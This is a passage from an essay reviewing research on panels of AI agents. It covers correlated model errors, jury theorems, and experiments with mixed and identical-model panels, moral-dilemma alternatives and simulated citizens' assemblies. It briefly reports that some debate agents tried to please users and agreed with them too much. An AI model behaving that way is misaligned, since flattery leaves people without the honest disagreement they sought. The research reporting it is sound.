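| Error correlation (r) | Effective size of six agents | Effective size of 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If agents' votes have a correlation of 0.6, six agents have an effective size of only 1.5 independent voters, and adding 94 more barely raises that number. Effective size measures how steady the average vote is, so it doesn't determine exactly how often the majority is right. Suppose seven agents, each right 60 per cent of the time, all give one shared judgement on 60 per cent of questions and judge independently on the rest. Their votes then have a correlation of 0.6, and the majority is right about 64 per cent of the time.

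### How correlated are real models?

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on yes-or-no questions with known answers. The models judged whether evidence supported a claim, whether a mathematical solution was correct, whether a program worked, and whether an answer was true or a common misconception. Each model answered each question once at temperature zero and three times at a temperature of 0.7, which adds randomness.

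Errors in repeated answers from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, so taking the majority of three answers from one model hardly reduced its errors. Between open models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6.

These figures need converting before they go into the formula for effective size. Li and Hai assume that a hidden score lies behind each vote, and they estimate the correlation between the scores, which is higher than the correlation between the votes. For voters who are right 60 per cent of the time, a score correlation of 0.84 corresponds to an r of about 0.63, and 0.6 corresponds to about 0.41. Six agents on one model therefore count as roughly 1.4 independent voters, and six agents on models from different families still count as only roughly two.

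Li and Hai also calculate the best that an infinitely large panel could do. If each agent is right with probability p and the scores have correlation ρ, the majority is right with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Agents that are right 80 per cent of the time would reach about 86 per cent if ρ is 0.6 and 82 per cent if it is 0.84.

Correlation also weakens the protection a unanimity rule offers. Suppose each of five agents has a 25 per cent chance of approving a bad proposal. Independent agents would all approve it about one time in 1,000, but perfectly correlated agents would all approve it one time in four. A hospital that lets doctors remove a ventilator only if every agent agrees would get far less protection than it expects.

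Unanimity can be a warning sign. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, suggest comparing how often a panel splits with how often independent voters of the same accuracy would split. Seven independent voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time are unanimous only about 3 per cent of the time. A panel that is unanimous much more often is either answering easy questions or making shared errors, and a user can't tell from the votes whether a unanimous panel is right.

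Human juries don't fully meet the theorem's conditions either. In their 2016 working paper *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that competence and independence conflict. If every member of a hospital committee reads the same briefing on survival scores, each member knows more, but a mistake in the briefing misleads them all. Copies of one model can share mistakes on any topic because they have the same training.

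### Different ways of solving a problem

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page simulated solvers that search for a solution instead of voting on one. Each solver looks for the highest of many random scores arranged in a circle, using a few fixed step sizes, such as 3, 7 and 12. It moves forward whenever one of those steps reaches a higher score and stops when none does. In a group, the next solver continues from where the last one stopped. A randomly chosen team did better than a team of the best individual solvers, because the best solvers tended to search in similar ways.

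Six copies of a solver finish at the same position as one working alone, because if one can't improve on a position, another with the same step sizes can't either.

Critics have attacked the broader claim that diversity beats ability. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that it misuses mathematics and that the arguments for it are "fundamentally flawed" (Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*). A replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models provide no reliable evidence of when. One weakness of Hong and Page's proof is that its pool of candidates is so large that the best performers are all copies of a single solver. This is an odd way to describe a team of human experts but a fair description of six agents on one model, so the narrower point that copies add nothing survives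 the criticism.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore uses Hong and Page's result to defend democracy in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argues that a larger, more inclusive group usually contains more ways of thinking about a problem and therefore tends to reach better decisions than a few experts. Her argument assumes that political questions have better and worse answers and that additional people bring new ways of thinking, but an additional agent running on the same model may bring very little that is new.

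Deliberation can also bring together evidence that different people hold. Bauer and Haret (2026), in *You All Need to Hear This*, model people who reveal what they know when they disagree with the majority. In one example, five pieces of evidence favour A and four favour B. Each of three people knows three pieces, and two of the three people favour A. The third then reveals two pieces of evidence for B, and everyone switches to B, the worse option. In very large groups, all the evidence is likely to come out, and the group can switch back. If all three people had known the same three pieces, nobody would have disagreed or had anything new to share. A designer can give agents different documents so that they have something to share, but Wan and colleagues found that agents can lose many of their facts as they talk.

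### Mixed and identical panels

Three experiments published between August and October 2026 tested whether copies of one model gain from working together.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put three small models in a group: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each model answered a question alone, and then the three exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds to try to agree. They estimated the number of discs in a jar, judged whether a conference had accepted a paper, looked for hidden sabotage by an AI agent, and forecast results at the 2026 World Cup. In all four tasks, the agreed answer was more accurate than the average of the group's opening answers. On the jar task, for example, the average squared error on a logarithmic scale fell from 0.195 to 0.164.

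The researchers also tested groups of three copies of one model on the jars and on 20 of the papers. None of the three models gained significantly from talking to copies of itself. On the jars, a Bayesian analysis gave moderate evidence of no gain. The researchers didn't test copies on sabotage or football.

In three of the four tasks, however, averaging the best model's separate answers beat the mixed groups' agreed answers. The best model was Google's on the jars and football but Anthropic's on the papers, so a designer couldn't have known in advance which one to use.

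Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested panels of judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about little-known scientific subjects, and then a panel read the debate and discussed it for three rounds. The instructions gave each judge a general belief about the subject, which was true for about half the judges and false for the rest. Identical panels used only Claude Sonnet 4. Mixed panels drew on five models and also gave the judges demographic personas. The table shows the percentage of individual judges on seven-member panels who chose the correct claim:

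| Panel | Before the debate | After reading the debate | After discussing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed models | 61.3 | 58.3 | 64.3 |
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 48.1 |

The mixed panels gained six points from discussion, a statistically significant change, while the identical panels' loss was not significant. The mixed panels had lost points while reading the debate, however, so they finished only three points above where they began.

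The researchers also tracked judges who were in the minority before the discussion. On identical panels, 16.5 per cent of those with the right answer gave it up, while only 8.6 per cent of those with the wrong answer corrected it. On mixed panels, 11.1 per cent gave up a right answer and 27.8 per cent corrected a wrong one.

Discussion didn't help people either. Human judges in groups of two to four were right 63 per cent of the time after reading the debate and 62 per cent after discussing it. Voting worked better, so even among people the case for deliberation is weaker than the case for combining separate judgements.

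The third experiment seems to contradict the other two. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had three samples of one open model, gpt-oss-120b, look for faulty steps in solutions to very hard mathematics problems. Each sample listed faults separately, then the three discussed them under a moderator that ran on the same model. The panel scored 82.3 out of 100 on balanced F1, which rewards catching faulty steps without flagging sound ones. That was 13 points above the best of its three members and about as good as panels of different models, which scored between 80 and 84. However, the panel did not beat the best model available, GPT-5.4, which scored 83.9 by itself.

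### Why copies gained in one experiment

Part of the difference comes from what each team compared discussion with. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues used the average of the group's separate answers, while Wang, Singh and colleagues used a single answer. When Wang, Singh and colleagues instead used a list of every fault any member had found, discussion did better on four of six panels and worse on two, and they conclude that most of the gain came from pooling separate findings. So neither study gives clear evidence that copies of one model gain much from the conversation itself, which fits Qian's view that debate mostly adds extra attempts.

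The benefit of using several copies of a model also depends on the task. Suppose each of three samples independently finds 40 per cent of the faults in a proof. Together they find 78 per cent, because a fault is missed only if all three miss it. A majority vote, which accepts a fault only if at least two samples found it, catches 35 per cent, fewer than one sample alone. Voting also did badly in the real experiment, scoring roughly 9 to 26 points below the verdicts that panels reached through discussion. A long proof has many steps, so random variation leads copies to examine different ones. A yes-or-no question leaves less room for variation, and Li and Hai found that repeat answers to such questions were nearly identical.

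Agents can also check a fault once another agent has pointed it out. Aksu shows that passing a check multiplies the odds that a claim is right by β/α, where β is the share of right claims the checker accepts and α is the share of wrong ones. If a claim has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and the checker accepts 90 per cent of right claims and 30 per cent of wrong ones, passing raises that chance to 82 per cent. The formula assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent of those of the agent that made the claim, so a copy of the same model is probably a weaker checker than the formula implies.

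Other differences between the experiments could also matter. The messages in Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' study averaged seven words, too short for much of an argument, while Wang, Singh and colleagues' agents reasoned at length.

A moral panel's task is more like searching for faults when it lists objections to a triage rule, and more like answering a yes-or-no question when it chooses between rules. Copies of one model may therefore be useful for compiling objections, provided they come up with new ones, even if their votes deserve little weight.

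### When nobody knows the answer

All of these experiments measured accuracy against a known answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in a later version of *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems. Someone who believes in moral truth can accept that assumption about ventilators, but she would still need evidence that each agent is right more often than not, and she has no known answers to test the agents against. If there is no moral truth, the majority has no correct answer to find, and polling more copies only measures the base model's leaning more precisely.

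The theorem also fits moral panels badly because their agents answer different questions. A juror votes for what she thinks is true, while a Kantian agent votes for what Kant's theory implies, whether or not the theory is correct. If three Kantians and three consequentialists split evenly over the reallocation rule, the tie reflects how many seats the designer gave each theory. The theorem fits better when all the agents represent the same theory. A designer could ask seven agents what Kantian ethics implies about the rule and take the majority answer, which would remove some random errors but not a misreading that all seven share.

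Hong and Page's argument assumes that all the solvers agree on which solutions are better. A consequentialist and a Kantian often don't, so an amendment that one considers an improvement can seem worse to the other. Part of the argument still applies if the group is looking for an option that is acceptable under every theory, as the moral parliament did when it settled on time limits.

Bauer and Haret's model defines the better option as the one with more pieces of evidence in its favour. Few people would count moral reasons this way, because one serious injustice can outweigh a dozen conveniences. Sharing facts is still useful. For example, if one agent's documents show how many patients die after losing a ventilator, both the Kantian and the consequentialist should take that into account.

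The argument that holds up best is that deliberation lets a group hear more reasons, because a reason can be judged regardless of who gives it. Suppose an agent points out that a patient who never gets a ventilator and a patient who loses one both die for lack of a machine, and asks why only the second death should count against a triage rule. A committee can judge this argument on its merits, even if the agent doesn't believe it and a copy of the same model is arguing the other side. But if five more agents repeat it, the committee has still heard only one argument, whereas each additional independent vote would have added weight.

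John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) attaches a stricter condition to this argument. Mill thought that people who know only their own side of a question don't really understand it, and that they should hear opposing arguments from "persons who actually believe them". By that standard, a language model told to play a Kantian seems a poor substitute for a Kantian. However, Mill's concern was that people should meet opposing arguments in their most persuasive form, which they wouldn't get from teachers who presented the arguments along with a refutation. He wrote that where an important truth has no opponents, people must imagine some and give them the strongest arguments a devil's advocate could invent. He also regretted that modern education had nothing to replace Socratic dialogue or medieval disputation.

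In Mill's view, simulated opponents have a place if they argue well, but real ones are better. A hospital, for example, can ask actual ventilator users and Kantians. Agents may also argue less persuasively when their persona doesn't suit the base model.

Mill argues that no one can know a reply is satisfactory unless the objector has a chance to show that it isn't. When an agent playing a Kantian accepts a consequentialist agent's reply, it may do so because the base model tends to agree, and a real Kantian might reject the same reply at once. A committee can use the arguments in a transcript without treating an agent's concession as evidence that its objection has been answered.

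### Do different personas restore diversity?

A defender of single-model panels can reply, with some force, that the agents aren't really copies because each has a different persona. According to the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, diversity in Hong and Page's study means differences in how people represent a problem and try to solve it, not necessarily differences in race, gender or age. In *Making the Difference*, Page attributes the gain in problem-solving to combining people's different tools. Good persona files supply something like these tools, since they give a Kantian and a consequentialist different questions to ask about a rule.

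Personas change what agents talk about. Zohny's two panels raised different arguments, and Tan and colleagues' cultural debates worked much less well without personas. But neither study measured whether the agents made different mistakes.

Carro and colleagues come closest to testing this. They instructed identical judges to hold opposing beliefs, split four to three, but the judges still gained nothing from discussion. This suggests that giving copies different beliefs isn't enough, although a single false belief about a scientific subject is much simpler than a persona for an ethical theory. The mixed panels combined different models with demographic personas, so the models, the personas or both could have produced the gain.

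Disagreement between personas doesn't prove that their errors are independent. The Kantian and the consequentialist may vote differently on the reallocation rule while accepting the same false claim about British law. The formula for effective size can also mislead. If a designer instructs one agent to oppose whatever the other supports, their errors have a correlation of −1, and the formula gives 2/(1 − 1), an infinite effective size. The vote is always one to one, so the average never varies but contains no information about which option is better.

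A proper test would compare panels that run on one model with panels that run on several, each with and without personas. Researchers could start with questions that have known answers and count how often two agents on a panel make the same mistake. For moral questions, lawyers and doctors could mark the factual errors in each transcript, and philosophers could mark the bad inferences. If agents with personas on one model shared errors nearly as often as agents without them, the reply that personas make up for the shared model would fail.

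Until someone runs this test, using several models is a reasonable precaution, especially for moral questions, where nobody can identify the best model in advance. The designer should also vary which model plays which persona. If the Kantian always runs on Gemini and the care ethicist on Claude, their disagreement could come from the companies' training. A disagreement that persists after the designer swaps the models is more likely to come from the theories.

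## Do simulated panels raise considerations that people miss?

A committee can use a good argument from a panel even if the panel's votes deserve little weight, and both Zohny and Jang and colleagues recommend simulations as a source of arguments. People who recommend this use may be making any of three claims, and each claim needs different evidence:

- *A panel lists more considerations than one model asked once.* To test this, someone has to count the distinct considerations in both outputs, after merging those that make the same point in different words. The single model should be allowed to write as much as the panel does.
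- *A panel lists considerations that competent people overlooked.* This needs a record of what those people thought of before they saw the panel's list, and a judgement about which additions matter.
- *People who read or join the debate think better afterwards.* This needs a test of their reasoning and a comparison group that spent the same time on something else.

A simulated panel could list 40 considerations that every hospital ethicist already knows. The same list could still help a student, to whom most of them would be new.

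### Panels against a single prompt

Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues (2024), in *Plurals*, present a public programming library for building panels. It can draw personas from the American National Election Studies, a survey of political opinion, by picking a real respondent and turning that person's answers into instructions for an agent. The designer then chooses one of four structures:

- In an *ensemble*, the agents answer separately and never see one another's work.
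- In a *chain*, each agent reads earlier answers and builds on them.
- In a *debate*, two agents reply to each other.
- In a *graph*, the designer decides who reads whom, and can give one agent more influence by sending its answer to more of the others.

A moderator can summarise a panel's responses. In one sample program, 20 simulated Americans, drawn at random, suggest ways to encourage recycling, and the moderator picks out the most novel ideas. This is close to what a committee would want if it were looking for arguments it had missed, but Ashkinaze and colleagues offer it only as an example of the code.

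Their experiments tested something else, which was whether a panel writes more appealing text than a single prompt. Twenty people in each experiment saw pairs of short texts and chose the one they preferred, without knowing which came from a panel:

| Text | Raters | How the panel wrote it | Choices that favoured the panel (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solar-panel company's product | Conservatives | Ten simulated conservatives say what they would want, and a moderator writes the text | 88 |
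| A charter school | Liberal parents | A model writes a draft, three simulated liberal parents criticise it, and another agent revises it | 69 |
| A homeless shelter in the rater's neighbourhood | Liberals | The same, with three simulated liberals | 66 |

One well-chosen detail can make a text more appealing, so these figures don't show that the panels raised more considerations. The best hint that they did comes from a pilot test. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked a model for a product that would appeal to conservatives, it tended to produce political clichés, such as a company founded by a veteran. The simulated conservatives mostly asked for practical things. The researchers think this helped the simulated conservatives raise concerns such as rural weather, but they didn't count the concerns in either set of texts.

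The comparison also favored the panel in several ways. The panel used 11 model calls for each solar-panel text and five for each of the others, while the single prompt used one. In the solar-panel experiment, the copywriting prompt asked what would "resonate with conservatives", while the agents said what they personally wanted. One model asked to list what ten different conservative homeowners might want could have found the same details. The panel's lead was smaller in the other two experiments, where the single model reasoned step by step before writing, but those experiments also used different topics, raters and panel structures.

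The wording of the single prompt probably matters a lot, since GPT-5.4 covered more of the philosophers' criteria when Zhu and Lazar asked it for a rubric instead of an argument. A panel should therefore have to beat a single prompt that asks for a list. It would probably beat a prompt that asks for an opinion, but that would be weak evidence that having several agents helps.

A panel's list also depends on how the system collects the agents' ideas. *Ethics Training Agents* first used a model to summarise the whole discussion at once, but the summary left out some ideas and invented others. It then had the model go through the discussion repeatedly, adding an idea only if nothing similar was already on the list. This method counts distinct ideas reasonably well. However, the system then cuts the list to at most ten affected groups or eight problems, partly by whether an idea came up repeatedly.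 A designer who wants to find what people miss should drop that criterion, because an idea that only one agent mentions may be the most useful one.

### Third options in moral dilemmas

The most direct comparison between models and people concerns the options they propose, not the full range of considerations they raise. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) had people and 13 models write two further options for each of 164 two-option dilemmas. Some dilemmas came from film plots and others from situations that an AI system might face. The study tested whether single models, rather than panels, can think of options beyond those they are given.

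One of the new options had to be a *compromise*, which keeps a central aim of each side through an explicit rule. The other had to be a *reframed alternative*, which changes the conflict by introducing a new principle, an overlooked group, or a different timescale or institution. If the ventilator dilemma offered only "reallocation" and "no removal", time limits would be a compromise, and asking nearby hospitals to share their machines would be a reframed alternative.

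The human writers were graduate students or people with graduate degrees. Each had half an hour of training and worked under supervision, without AI tools. Three groups of people then rated their work against that of three models:

- Sixty-one people recruited online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, chose between pairs of alternatives.
- Two evaluators from the pool of writers scored 100 cases against a checklist for quality.
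- Three philosophy specialists designed and applied checklists for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics to 80 cases.

The first three rows below show how often each source won its paired comparisons, so 50 is average. The last two rows give checklist scores out of 100 for reframed alternatives.

| | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen 3.5 122B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromises, overall preference | 29.3 | 58.0 | 57.2 | 57.2 |
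| Reframed alternatives, overall preference | 23.7 | 67.7 | 55.2 | 53.5 |
| Reframed alternatives, feasibility | 43.0 | 43.8 | 59.3 | 33.8 |
| Moral novelty | 66.5 | 91.0 | 83.8 | 82.3 |
| Addresses the underlying issue | 69.8 | 91.5 | 84.0 | 84.5 |

The models also scored higher than people on all three ethical checklists, and GPT-5 scored highest. These results are good evidence that a model can write a sensible third option when asked, and that philosophers will find it defensible. Designers who give a panel a fixed set of options, as Zohny did, may be wasting one of the model's more useful abilities.

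It is much less clear whether the models had new moral insights. The "moral novelty" item scores whether an alternative introduces a principle or way of deciding that is absent from the two original options. Sharing machines between hospitals might score well, since neither reallocation nor no removal includes it, but any intensive-care manager would already have asked nearby hospitals for machines. The checklist has no item for whether a competent person would have thought of the idea.

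The human writers also had little time. They were expected to finish at least 15 dilemmas in about two hours, which left eight minutes or less to write both alternatives for each. An ethics committee would spend far longer on a single case and could ask for more facts. Fluency may also have helped the models in the paired comparisons, because the raters were native English speakers while the writers needed only enough English to do the task.

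Another result from the same study suggests that the models' advantage may not matter much in practice. Choi, Yang and colleagues asked a separate group of people to choose among all four options in each dilemma. Participants chose one of the new options 60.4 per cent of the time when people had written them and 62.2 per cent when GPT-5 had. The comparison is rough because the two sets of dilemmas were different and the researchers had filtered GPT-5's alternatives. But if GPT-5 had regularly found much better alternatives, people would probably have chosen them more often.

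Fifteen language models behaved very differently when they made the same choice. On average, they chose new options 41 per cent of the time when people had written them and 82 per cent when GPT-5 had. Differences between the dilemmas may also explain part of this gap, but the gap is still a good reason not to let a model judge whether a panel's ideas are valuable.

In the dilemmas about AI systems, GPT-5's reframed alternatives also covered a narrower range of values than people's did. Another model sorted the values in each alternative into 16 classes. Protection and truthfulness made up 39 per cent of GPT-5's total, while the two most common classes accounted for 26 per cent of the human total. Qwen's alternatives were about as varied as people's. A panel running only on GPT-5 might therefore produce many well-written suggestions that appeal to the same few values.

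### Testing a panel against experts

None of these experiments compared a panel with an ethics committee, an expert checklist or citizens' submissions to a public consultation. Zhu and Lazar's comparison with the philosophers' rubrics comes closest, but it measured how much of the rubrics a model could reproduce. A consideration that GPT-5.4 listed and the philosophers had missed would not have raised the model's coverage.

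A study of the second claim should use cases that the models can't have read about. Ventilators are a poor choice, because doctors and philosophers wrote so much about them during the COVID-19 pandemic that a model could find good points simply by repeating theirs. Unpublished cases from hospital ethics committees, with identifying details changed, would be better. For each case:

1. Ten experts, including clinicians, ethicists, lawyers and people the decision affects, separately write down everything the hospital should consider. They then combine their lists and spend another half hour looking for gaps.
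2. A second group of ten does the same without seeing the first group's list.
3. A panel and a single prompt each produce a list. Both use the same model, generate the same amount of text in total and submit the same number of items.
4. An editor rewrites every item in the same plain style and mixes them together, so that fluent writing doesn't reveal the source.
5. Human judges who don't know where an item came from mark whether it is already on the first group's list, whether it is true, and whether it should affect the decision.

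The second group of experts matters because any ten people will miss something that ten others would notice. Suppose the panel adds three important points to the first group's list, the single prompt adds three, and the second group adds four. The second claim would then be true, since the panel found three things that competent people had missed. But the hospital could have got as many from one prompt, or slightly more from a few extra colleagues. The panel would be worth running if neither the prompt nor the colleagues had found its three points.

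The two expert lists also give a rough estimate of how many important considerations there are in total. If the first group lists 30 and the second lists 28, with 24 on both lists, then the second group found 24/30, or 80 per cent, of what the first group found. If it also found 80 per cent of all the important considerations, the total is 28/0.8 = 35, and the first group missed about five. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way. The estimate is too low if both groups tend to miss the same considerations, so a panel that regularly added more than five important ones to the first list would be evidence that they do.

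The judges should also count the false and trivial items. A list with three valuable additions and 30 useless ones may not be worth a busy committee's time, especially if someone has to check every factual claim. Researchers would need to repeat the procedure on perhaps 30 cases, because a panel might do well on one case only because its personas happened to suit it.

### Arguing with several agents

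For the third claim, the evidence comes from three tools in which people take part in the discussion themselves.

*ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) describes a website where a user discusses a topic of their choice with two agents that run on different models. A moderator agent decides who speaks next and brings the user in at least once every three turns. Another agent keeps a running list of the main points, agreements, open questions and arguments. Twelve people tried it and filled in a questionnaire. All agreed that it helped them consider multiple perspectives, and 11 wanted to use such a system again.

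These answers show that people liked the tool, but the researchers didn't test reasoning or ask a comparison group to use an ordinary chatbot, so the answers don't show that anyone reasoned better. Turkstra and colleagues say that such a comparison is still needed. One participant thought the agents agreed with users too much, and the researchers also noticed that the agents sometimes tried to please the user and sometimes disagreed only superficially. Instructions for one agent to thank other participants and make the conversation enjoyable may have encouraged the attempts to please.

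*Ethics Training Agents* reports a larger study, in which 45 science and engineering students worked in 15 groups of three. Each group spent about an hour discussing a smart contact lens that records its wearer's memories, joined by three agents that represented care ethics, deontology and pragmatism. The students rated their own ethical awareness and reasoning before and after the discussion, using statements such as "I am aware that product design can unintentionally disadvantage certain groups". Their ratings rose by 1.43 standard deviations for awareness and 1.28 for reasoning, both very large gains.

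People who have just spent an hour discussing whom a product might harm are likely to agree with that statement, regardless of what they learned. The study had no control group and no follow-up test, so the gains could have come from the human discussion, the novelty or the wording of the questions.

The interviews are more informative. One student had described stakeholders only as everyone indirectly affected by the lens, until an agent suggested a specific example, a pedestrian walking down the street. Another had mentioned a "data manager" without much thought. When an agent asked what he meant, he explained that this person could misuse users' private information. He identified the risk himself, in response to a question that a fellow student considered too obvious to ask. Agents may help people notice things by asking simple questions as well as by supplying arguments.

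The students still rated their human peers above all three agents for contribution, diversity of perspective and influence on their thinking. They complained that the agents accepted almost every point and rarely explained their reasoning. Yet they put 59 of their 74 questions (80 per cent) to agents, compared with the 60 per cent expected if they had chosen among the other five participants at random. Several found it less awkward to question an AI than a classmate. The agents may therefore have drawn questions away from the students' classmates, whose contributions they rated higher.

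CONSIDER, a prototype described in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is designed for subjects such as abortion and immigration, where people often feel that an opposing view attacks who they are. One agent helps the user to state her position, another writes a profile of someone who rejects it, and a third argues from that profile. Because the profile is complete before the argument starts, the opponent should be less likely to drift towards the user's view. Other agents analyse the conversation afterwards. The user argues with only one opponent, so the system is less like a panel for her than its design suggests.

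Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER at a seminar in February 2026. They discussed its risks but did not measure whether it works. Users might become more entrenched, treat the exchange as a contest, or let the system put their beliefs into words for them. The opposing views might also come from a narrow range and look more diverse than they are.

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues point out that moving towards the middle of an opinion scale, which some chatbot studies count as a success, may not reflect better thinking. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 on immigration may have reconsidered her view, grown tired or deferred to the machine. She could also think better without moving at all, because, as Mill argued, hearing the other side can help a person understand her own.

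A better test would ask participants, a week later and without AI, to write the best case for the view they reject. People who hold that view would then judge whether the case was fair. The test could compare four groups: people who had argued with a panel, talked to a single chatbot, read a one-page list of the panel's arguments, or done none of these. If the list worked as well as the debate, a hospital could give its committee the list instead of having them spend an hour debating the panel.

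## May simulated participants replace real ones in public decisions?

A hospital committee that reads a simulated panel's arguments still has to make its own decision. A health authority could go further by replacing a real consultation with a simulated one and treating the agents' verdict as the public's. Today's agents would often get the public's answer wrong, as they did on the Shin-Kori reactors. But better data and models may improve their forecasts, so the question is whether even a perfect forecast would justify replacing real participants.

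### If the forecast were perfect

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) discusses a strict standard that Jarrett and colleagues proposed in 2025, under which an agent represents a person if it reaches the same collective outcome she would have reached. Suppose 100 agents meet this standard. A health authority asks them about ventilators, and they choose Zohny's lottery rule by 62 votes to 38, exactly as the 100 people they represent would have after a weekend of discussion. The authority then adopts the rule without telling any of those people.

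Even if a real panel would have chosen the same rule as the simulated agents, nobody gave the agents permission to choose it. Similarly, a woman can object if her father accepts a marriage proposal for her, even one she would have accepted, because the decision was hers.

Nobody is accountable for a simulated panel's vote either. A member of a real panel can explain to her neighbours why she supported the lottery rule, and they can tell her what she overlooked. Hausladen and colleagues note Habermas's view that people judge arguments by their truth, sincerity and normative rightness. A reader can check whether an agent's claims are true and its principles sound, but it makes little sense to ask whether the agent is sincere, because nobody is vouching for what it wrote.

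The 100 people also miss whatever they would have gained from taking part. Low and colleagues point out that theorists such as Habermas and James Fishkin value deliberation partly because it changes what people want. If agents do all the arguing, a woman who would have been persuaded to support the lottery rule still opposes it, but has to live under it. DemocracyNext's *Deliberative Muscles & AI* introduces a paper that claims more broadly that citizens' assemblies are valuable partly because participants practise skills that democracy depends on.

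In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects even to letting a real citizens' assembly decide for everyone else, because people who weren't there would have to defer blindly to its conclusions. On her view, the arguments about a law have to reach citizens, even if they would have accepted the law on hearing them. A simulated assembly does worse by this standard, since not even its supposed members have heard the arguments.

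A defender of simulation can reply that people accept many decisions they took no part in. If a health authority may often set a triage rule without asking anyone, the defender can argue, it shouldn't need permission to consult some agents first. I think this reply works for an official who uses the simulation as advice and takes responsibility for the decision, but she still may not claim that the public approved the rule.

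Authorities also have a practical reason to keep consulting people. Opinions change, and an authority that stopped would have no new results to check its forecasts against.

### The case for simulating anyway

Real deliberation is expensive and uncommon. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* reports more than 1,000 assemblies and similar processes worldwide, but describes them as slow and hard to scale. Few people can take part in each one. In *Prove pratiche di democrazia*, King (2026) describes watching a few dozen people chosen by lot spend a weekend in Brussels discussing the city's rubbish. In a region of 500,000 people, an assembly of 100 would include one resident in 5,000.

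Assemblies are also politically fragile. Swissinfo's *Are citizens’ assemblies on the decline in an era of eroding democracy?* reports that the canton of Geneva cancelled its 2026 assembly shortly before the start, after years of preparation and with 1,000 people registered. The main objection was that the assembly lacked a specific mandate. A simulated assembly would have been cheaper, but it would have had even less of a mandate.

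Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, in *Testing Deliberative Democracy Through Digital Twins*, propose a use that leaves the decision with people. Organisers would simulate an assembly in order to design a better real one. (They use "digital twin" for a model of a whole community that researchers keep updating with real data, not for a copy of one person.) The simulation could compare:

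- ways of recruiting members, such as a pure lottery, a weighted lottery or a call for volunteers;
- expert presentations and private reading as ways to inform them;
- one session and several;
- majority voting and consensus.

Organisers would first check the model against a past event, such as a city's budget vote. Novelli and colleagues would not simulate what happens after an assembly, such as whether publishing its report increases trust, because they think this depends too much on local circumstances. They suggest studying real surveys and voting records instead.

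Some of these tests look much more promising than others. Recruitment depends mostly on who accepts an invitation, and an organiser can plan for that from past response rates without any agents. If young people accept half as often as older people, she needs to send twice as many invitations for each young person's seat. Comparing one session with several requires agents that respond to one another as people do. The Korean agents reached nearly the same positions whether or not they could hear their peers, so they would probably make every discussion format look equally good.

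Simulations may be most useful for preparing an agenda or a briefing. Agents could read a draft briefing and list the questions it leaves open, and the organisers could decide which to answer before the assembly meets. Dismissing an irrelevant question would take the organisers a few minutes, and the real participants could still raise anything the agents missed.

### Who controls the voice

Two existing systems use language models in deliberation without inventing the participants. They differ from a simulated public, and from each other, in how much control people have over what is said for them:

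| | Simulated public | Habermolt | Habermas Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who states a person's view | An agent, using demographic facts, a survey or an interview | An agent, using its notes from interviewing her | She does, in writing |
| Whether she agreed to take part | Not necessarily | Yes, but not to each contribution | Yes |
| What she can do about a mistake | Usually nothing | Edit or withdraw the text afterwards | Criticise the draft of the group's statement |
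| Who writes the group's statement | A model, if there is one | Agents write candidates and rank them | A model, using people's opinions and criticisms |

Tessler and colleagues presented the *Habermas Machine* in 2024. People in the United Kingdom wrote their opinions on subjects such as immigration, Brexit and the minimum wage. A language model drafted a statement of the group's common ground, the participants criticised the draft, and the model revised it. According to Low and colleagues, participants rated the model's statements above those of human mediators.

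The model still influences the result through what it emphasises and how it words the compromise. But each participant can check whether the statement reflects what she wrote. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) oppose the enthusiasm for such tools, an attitude they describe as dominant among people who work on deliberative democracy.

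The Habermas Machine saves the mediator's time, but participants must still read, write and come back for the next round. Low and colleagues built *Habermolt*, a public website, to remove this demand on participants' time. An agent interviews a user and keeps notes on her views. At intervals she sets, it reviews the open deliberations and joins those for which it judges its notes sufficient. It writes an opinion on her behalf, may propose a statement for the whole group, and ranks all the proposed statements.

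The website combines these rankings by the *Schulze method*, which compares the statements two at a time. If the majorities form a cycle, as they can in a moral parliament, the larger majorities take precedence. The deliberation has no rounds. When an agent adds a statement, the website places it in the middle of every existing ranking and recalculates the winner, and the other agents can move it later. A user can edit her agent's notes, opinions and rankings at any time, and a weekly email shows her one contribution that another model has flagged because it may misrepresent her.

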